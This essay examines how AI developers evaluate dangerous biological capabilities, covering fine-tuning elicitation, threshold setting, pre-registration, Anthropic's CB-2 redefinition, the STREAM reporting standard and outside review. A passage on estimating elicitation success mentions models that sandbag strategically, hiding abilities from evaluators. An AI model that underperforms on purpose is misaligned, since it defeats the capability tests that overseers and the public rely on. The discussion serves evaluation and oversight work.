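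Even so, when they trained filtered models on deliberately false documents about biological threats, the models' scores often went up. False documents shouldn't teach correct facts, so the researchers suspect that the biological vocabulary helped the models exploit patterns in the test. Evaluators can guard against this by keeping some questions out of training and by testing the model again in a different format.

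Fine-tuning may also damage other skills. Donoway and colleagues note that a model trained for too long can get worse at new questions, and its EDL can then even be negative. A model might also get better at short biology questions while losing some ability to plan or use tools, and then fail a long task it could have completed before. Evaluators should save several versions during training, check each version's general abilities, and report the best result on each task.

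Finally, the evaluators may be less skilled than some attackers. Greenblatt and colleagues specialize in this kind of work, but they had trouble getting one widely used type of reinforcement learning to work and left it out. A less experienced team with three weeks will leave out more. A developer's own staff usually know the model better than outsiders do, but they may have no expert in the relevant biology.

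### How reassuring is a low score?

The answer depends mostly on how often the evaluators' fine-tuning would have worked. Let *q* be the chance, before the test, that the model's ceiling is at or above the threshold. Let *r* be the chance that the evaluators would get the model to the threshold if so. If they fail, the remaining chance that the ceiling is at or above the threshold is

*q*(1 − *r*) / (*q*(1 − *r*) + 1 − *q*).

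Suppose *q* is 20%, as it was for the cricket developer deciding whether to add safeguards. A low score reduces the chance to about 2.4% if the evaluators' training works 90% of the time, but only to about 11% if it works half the time. The developer's break-even point was about 4%, so it could leave the safeguards off in the first case but not in the second, even though the model's score might be the same in both.

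Evaluators rarely report anything like *r*, but they could estimate part of it. A colleague could take a copy of the model, hide an ability behind a password, and ask the evaluators to recover it without the password. If they fail, their low score on the real model is only weak evidence that it lacks the ability. Success would be some evidence that they would have found an ability of that kind in the real model, though a model that sandbags strategically might be harder to correct.

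This check doesn't cover abilities that an attacker might add. Measuring how the score changes with the amount of training material can help with those. Suppose the cricket model scores 60% after 1,000 pages, 62% after 2,000 and 64% after 4,000, and the evaluators then run out of pages. The model is still below the 65% threshold, but doubling the material again would probably push it above. If it had scored 64% all three times, more of the same material would be unlikely to help, and an attacker would need better material or a better method.

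## Who sets the thresholds and checks the testing

A low score is reassuring only to the extent that evaluators tried to get a high one, and usually only the developer knows how hard they tried. The developer also sets the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides what to publish. To judge whether it estimated the capability ceiling properly, outsiders must rely on what it discloses or on a reviewer to whom it has given access.

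The law doesn't change this much. Stelling and colleagues explain that California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own. What counts as a violation is legally unclear. The fines also give companies a reason to write their frameworks loosely.

### From a threshold in words to a score

OpenAI's High threshold depends on whether a model can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance". No test measures that directly, so someone has to decide which scores would count as meeting the threshold. When METR reviewed the gpt-oss study, it asked OpenAI for clear criteria, such as which expert baselines a model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it used "a holistic process that includes eval results, threat models, available safeguards, and more".

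METR raised the point again after the paper came out. This time OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. Pre-registration means recording, before a test, how you will interpret the result. OpenAI didn't share the thresholds, its reasons for choosing them, or how it had registered them. Readers therefore couldn't check whether gpt-oss had stayed below the thresholds.

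OpenAI's two answers are compatible, because under its policy the company treats test scores as indications and decides by judging all the evidence. There is a good argument for this approach, since a company bound to a fixed score would have had to act on the inflated results from the early version of the protocol test. But outsiders who can't see the thresholds can't tell whether the company used its judgement to correct a bad test or to excuse an inconvenient result.

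OpenAI has since become more open, and its system card for GPT-6 Astra gives an indicative threshold for each of the four High tests. These thresholds alone don't determine whether a model is High, because that also depends on how the test results are combined. The model passed three tests if refusals count as correct answers and two if they count as wrong. It would be High under a rule that required passing any one test, but not under a rule that required all four. Under a rule that required three, the verdict would depend on how refusals were counted. OpenAI treated the model as High, which seems right, but the scores alone don't show which rule it would apply to a closer case.

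Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about Claude Mythos 5.2. He thinks Anthropic's decisions about thresholds usually turn out well, but he calls them "ultimately a function of vibes". The best feasibility score in the bacteriophage exercise was 3 out of 10. That score would have been much more informative if Anthropic had decided before the exercise whether a 5 would be enough for CB-2, its upper biology threshold.

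### What pre-registration would fix

Suppose the cricket developer has four quizzes and a model right at the threshold, so that it has an even chance of falling below the threshold on each. If the results are independent, the chance that it falls below on at least one is 1 − 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or about 94%. A developer that can decide afterwards which quiz matters most could therefore nearly always call the model safe, whereas the chance would be 50% if it had to name the decisive quiz beforehand.

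METR would ideally like developers to publish defined thresholds and not update them for each new model. This is difficult when a company adds new tests, so as a compromise, METR suggests that the company update its thresholds regularly but share them with the public or outside reviewers before running any test that uses them.

A looser version might suit companies that prefer holistic judgement. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that a developer publish examples of results that would indicate a substantially higher risk than it expects. The developer could still change its mind when the results came in, as long as it explained why.

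Pre-registration wouldn't help if the threshold was badly set, like the fivefold uplift in Anthropic's planning trial, which no model could have reached. Registering a score also doesn't commit evaluators to any level of effort. If the cricket developer registers only "65%", its evaluators can stop at the 61% they get with a search tool and never try retraining. The developer should therefore also register the effort budget and the methods it will try.

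A company could also run a test informally, see roughly how the model does, and then register a threshold just above that result. Thresholds that stay the same across models are harder to manipulate this way, because the company has to set them before the later models exist. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a step-by-step guide by researchers at several universities, covers both planning an AI evaluation and reporting it.

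### Anthropic's new definition of CB-2

A developer can also change the threshold itself. Anthropic revised CB-2 in version 3.3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on May 26, 2026, and listed the change in its *Risk Report* (2026) that August. This was at least the second time in little over a year that the company had changed how it described its upper threshold for these weapons.

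| Version of the policy | What a model at the upper threshold could do |
|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | Substantially uplift the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes |
| Before 3.3, early 2026 | Assist "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Functionally substitute for scarce, world-leading expertise |

Anthropic said it made the 2026 change "to better track the threat model of concern". ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that Anthropic described the change as a clarification and not a substantive revision.

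That description is hard to accept entirely, because the two wordings could lead to different verdicts on the same model. The graders estimated that Mythos 5.2 saved its teams a lot of time, mostly on reading and computation. That is real assistance to a team with experts, and it might have counted under the old wording, depending on how much Anthropic required. Under the new wording, the model's poor scientific judgement counts heavily against it, because judgement is a large part of what a world-leading specialist provides.

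The new wording does have advantages. Almost any good research tool assists experts, so a model that adds little danger could cross a threshold based on assistance. Scarce expertise is also a more specific test target, and Anthropic designed its team exercises with that in mind.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic now considers only that one. A model might, for example, make ordinary specialists so much faster that a team could try many more approaches, even if the model never matched the best person in the field. He also objects more generally that thresholds were originally meant to settle in advance what a company would do if a model had a given capability, but he now expects companies to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless, and to act anyway if a model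 looks dangerous without crossing it.

He thinks companies should sometimes be able to relax a rule, since otherwise they would have a reason never to write a strict one. But he wants much stronger evidence before they do, especially when a decision about a particular model is approaching. He thinks they should honour a threshold even when they believe that crossing it "should not count".

Outsiders can at least see that this threshold changed, because Anthropic publishes every version of its policy, most of them with a marked-up comparison with the previous one. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification, and argue that without a log of changes nobody can easily tell such weakening from sensible adaptation. Anthropic could also rate its next model under both the old and the new definition. If the results agreed, the charge that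 it had narrowed the threshold would matter much less.

### A standard for reporting tests

A clear threshold is of little use if readers can't tell how the company tested the model. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and non-profits to draw up *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. Some of its authors work at METR and SecureBio, which also review models.

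STREAM has 28 criteria, each worth one point, half a point or nothing. Several of them deal with problems that have come up repeatedly with capability ceilings:

- The developer must name the exact version of the model it tested, list the safeguards that were active, and describe its elicitation methods in enough detail.
- It should give the scores that would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and disclose whether it chose them before the test.
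- It should explain what evidence would have changed its conclusion, how long its staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone notably disagreed.

McCaslin and colleagues also wrote sample passages. In one, a developer has registered that a score below 60% is strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting ability, while a higher score is only minor evidence for it and calls for more testing. A low score is stronger evidence because the hypothetical test is easier than real laboratory work. Another sample describes the attackers as a small group of novices with about $15,000, a more exact budget than most developers have published.

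The standard covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could run a weak test, describe it perfectly and fully meet the standard. But a reader would then be able to see that the test was weak, which is often impossible now. The first version also leaves out details that reports of trials with people need, such as how the researchers recruited and trained the participants.

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three model reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human or automated grading, which left 23 to compare. At least one company fully met each of eight criteria for at least one test. Companies only partly met another eight, and none met the other seven.

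Individual tests scored lower than that, because each company tended to leave out different things. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for its protocol test but only 8 of 22 for its long-form questions. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

Seven items were missing from all three reports, including a full account of elicitation. The companies gave some basic information about it, but not enough for a reader to judge whether a score was close to the model's real ability or whether better-adapted methods would have raised it. None of the companies included a sample question or specified what results would have overturned its conclusions.

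Small omissions can change what a score appears to mean. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on an early variant of the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used an easier format in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models in the harder format, which requires finding every correct answer, o3 got 44% and o1 got 35%. The easier format probably left too little room for o3's advantage to show.

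Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, and the model outscored them on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the others. The comparison is a little unfair to the experts, who had taken the harder format of the virology test, but it still gives readers a much better idea of how capable the model is.

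These results shouldn't count too harshly against the companies, because the three reports came out before STREAM and were among the most detailed of their time. Many other developers would probably have scored lower. Two of the analysts independently assessed most of the tests, all three settled disagreements together, and they invited each company to object before the assessment was finished. But the analysts had also helped write STREAM.

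Nobody seems to have published a similar scoring of the 2026 system cards. Some gaps have clearly narrowed, since OpenAI now gives indicative thresholds and shows how scores change with reasoning effort. A new scoring would show whether descriptions of elicitation have improved as much.

### Arrangements for outside review

A reviewer with access to the model might find errors in work the company didn't describe, which readers can't check. Brundage (2026) argues that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Checks inside the companies are often weak too. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of twelve companies no marks for internal audit.

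The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessments can confirm a company's claims, add independent methods, and supply expertise the company lacks. How well they do this depends on what the reviewer is allowed to see, test and publish.

| Review | What the reviewer did | Who chose the methods | Conditions on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on gpt-oss, 2025 | Examined OpenAI's methods and results | OpenAI, with METR's advice | OpenAI had to approve METR's post |
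| SecureBio on GPT-6.2 Astra, 2026 | Ran its own tests on several versions | SecureBio, with suggestions from OpenAI | SecureBio published a full technical report |

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement. METR says that OpenAI's review of the post didn't change its conclusions, but that it did make one material edit. In discussing how OpenAI responded to its request for clear threshold criteria, METR had compared the published paper with an earlier draft. OpenAI considers such drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the comparison. The deleted passage may have been harmless, but it concerned the point on which METR was least satisfied. Readers know about the edit only because METR disclosed it, and they can't judge the passage for themselves.

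OpenAI also decided what METR should look at. An earlier version of its guidelines for reviewers had invited recommendations about safeguards as well, but the final version covered only elicitation and further tests. METR's narrow review was still useful because it led OpenAI to correct a faulty test, but it shouldn't be read as an endorsement of the release.

SecureBio had more freedom with GPT-6.2 Astra, which helped it find the version that rarely refused hazardous requests. A reviewer who only read OpenAI's description of its tests, as METR mostly did for gpt-oss, might have missed that version.

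SecureBio aims to follow AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard for transparent independent assessments, and its full report includes a review of the assessment against that standard. Readers can use the standard as a common list for comparing assessments. But SecureBio did the review itself, and it needed OpenAI's permission to test the model before release. An evaluator that depends on companies for access has some reason not to upset them, even if its staff are honest.

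A reviewer who can test a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, or retrain the model, is less likely to miss a dangerous ability or to mistake a flaw in the test for evidence of one. The EU's Code of Practice calls for companies to give outside evaluators appropriate access but doesn't explain what that means in practice, so a company could offer much less than an evaluator needs to estimate the model's highest capability.

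Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has also allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who can appoint members of the company's board, to request an outside review of a risk report. The policy requires the trust to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. This takes part of the decision away from the managers whose work is under review. The trust had not requested a review of the August report, and Mowshowitz thinks it should request one next time.

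Government institutes don't depend on a company's goodwill for their income, and they are better placed than most private evaluators to handle dangerous information. Several developers already share test details with them. But governments can be secretive too. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (September 2026), organised by the advocacy group ARI, urged the US President to publish the voluntary framework under which the federal government reviews frontier models. The signatories accepted that some portions might have to stay private, but they objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access while the public can't see the rules.

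### Secrecy and scrutiny

Developers have good reasons to withhold some of this information. A list of the steps at which a model failed could show an attacker where to look for help elsewhere, and a detailed account of successful elicitation could save the attacker weeks of work. Published questions may also enter the training data of later models, which would then score well by remembering the answers. Elicitation methods can be commercially valuable, though that is a weaker reason to withhold evidence about public safety.

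The argument for scrutiny is that companies make mistakes and have an interest in the results. McCaslin and colleagues point to Merck, which obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years, and to Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests. Nothing suggests that an AI developer has done the same with its biology results. But readers of the system cards would have trouble telling if one had, and a company that has hidden nothing would benefit from being able to prove it.

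The two arguments conflict only in part, because much of what outsiders ask for isn't hazardous. Knowing the number of questions on a test, the experts' average score, or a threshold of 54% wouldn't help anyone make a weapon. The arguments do conflict over test content, detailed results and elicitation methods, and there are several ways to reduce that conflict.

The simplest approach is to publish the harmless parts of an evaluation. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues that disclosure helps others interpret a result, judge its limits and, where feasible, repeat the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the Canadian proposal as maximum transparency with "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain their aims and methods but withhold dangerous datasets. STREAM similarly includes a sample question with the pathogen and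 procedure blacked out but the format and difficulty still visible.

A developer can show details it doesn't publish to an independent party, who then states publicly what they found. STREAM gives credit for this. This approach would suit OpenAI's pilot with two pandemic experts, whose detailed findings the company kept private. A government institute could read the conversations and say whether the verdict was a fair summary, without revealing anything the model wrote.

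METR has done something close to this outside biology. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* draws on a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its February 2026 risk report. METR tries to mark each place where its conclusions depend on evidence the public can't see, so that readers can tell where they have to trust METR.

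A company that wants to keep its thresholds private could also prove that it set them before testing. It would put them in a file with some random text and publish the file's cryptographic hash, a short string that doesn't reveal the contents but would change if anyone edited them. After the tests, a reviewer could open the file and check that it produces the same hash. The company would have to register only one file per model, because otherwise it could prepare several and reveal the most convenient.

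### Thresholds for biological AI tools

All these arrangements depend on a company with a safety policy being responsible for the model. Biological AI tools, which are specialised systems for work such as predicting or designing proteins, often have no such company, and many come from university laboratories.

The think tank RAND proposed thresholds for AI-enabled biological tools in December 2026. In *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Lee and five co-authors (2026) set out an "if-then" framework that links specific hazardous capabilities to policy responses. They also recommend steps policymakers can take before a tool reaches a threshold. They argue that no existing mechanism ties safeguards to particular advances in these tools, and that current rules can't respond to a new hazard in near real time.

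Because the proposal comes from outside the developers, a company can't relax the threshold just before a release. The proposal also gives governments something to prepare for, which a company's private criteria can't. But somebody still has to test whether a tool has reached the threshold, and a university laboratory that posts its code online may not have the money for an evaluation or any obligation to publish one. A government that adopted the framework would need to decide who tests such a tool, how much effort they should put in, and whether they can finish before the laboratory releases it.
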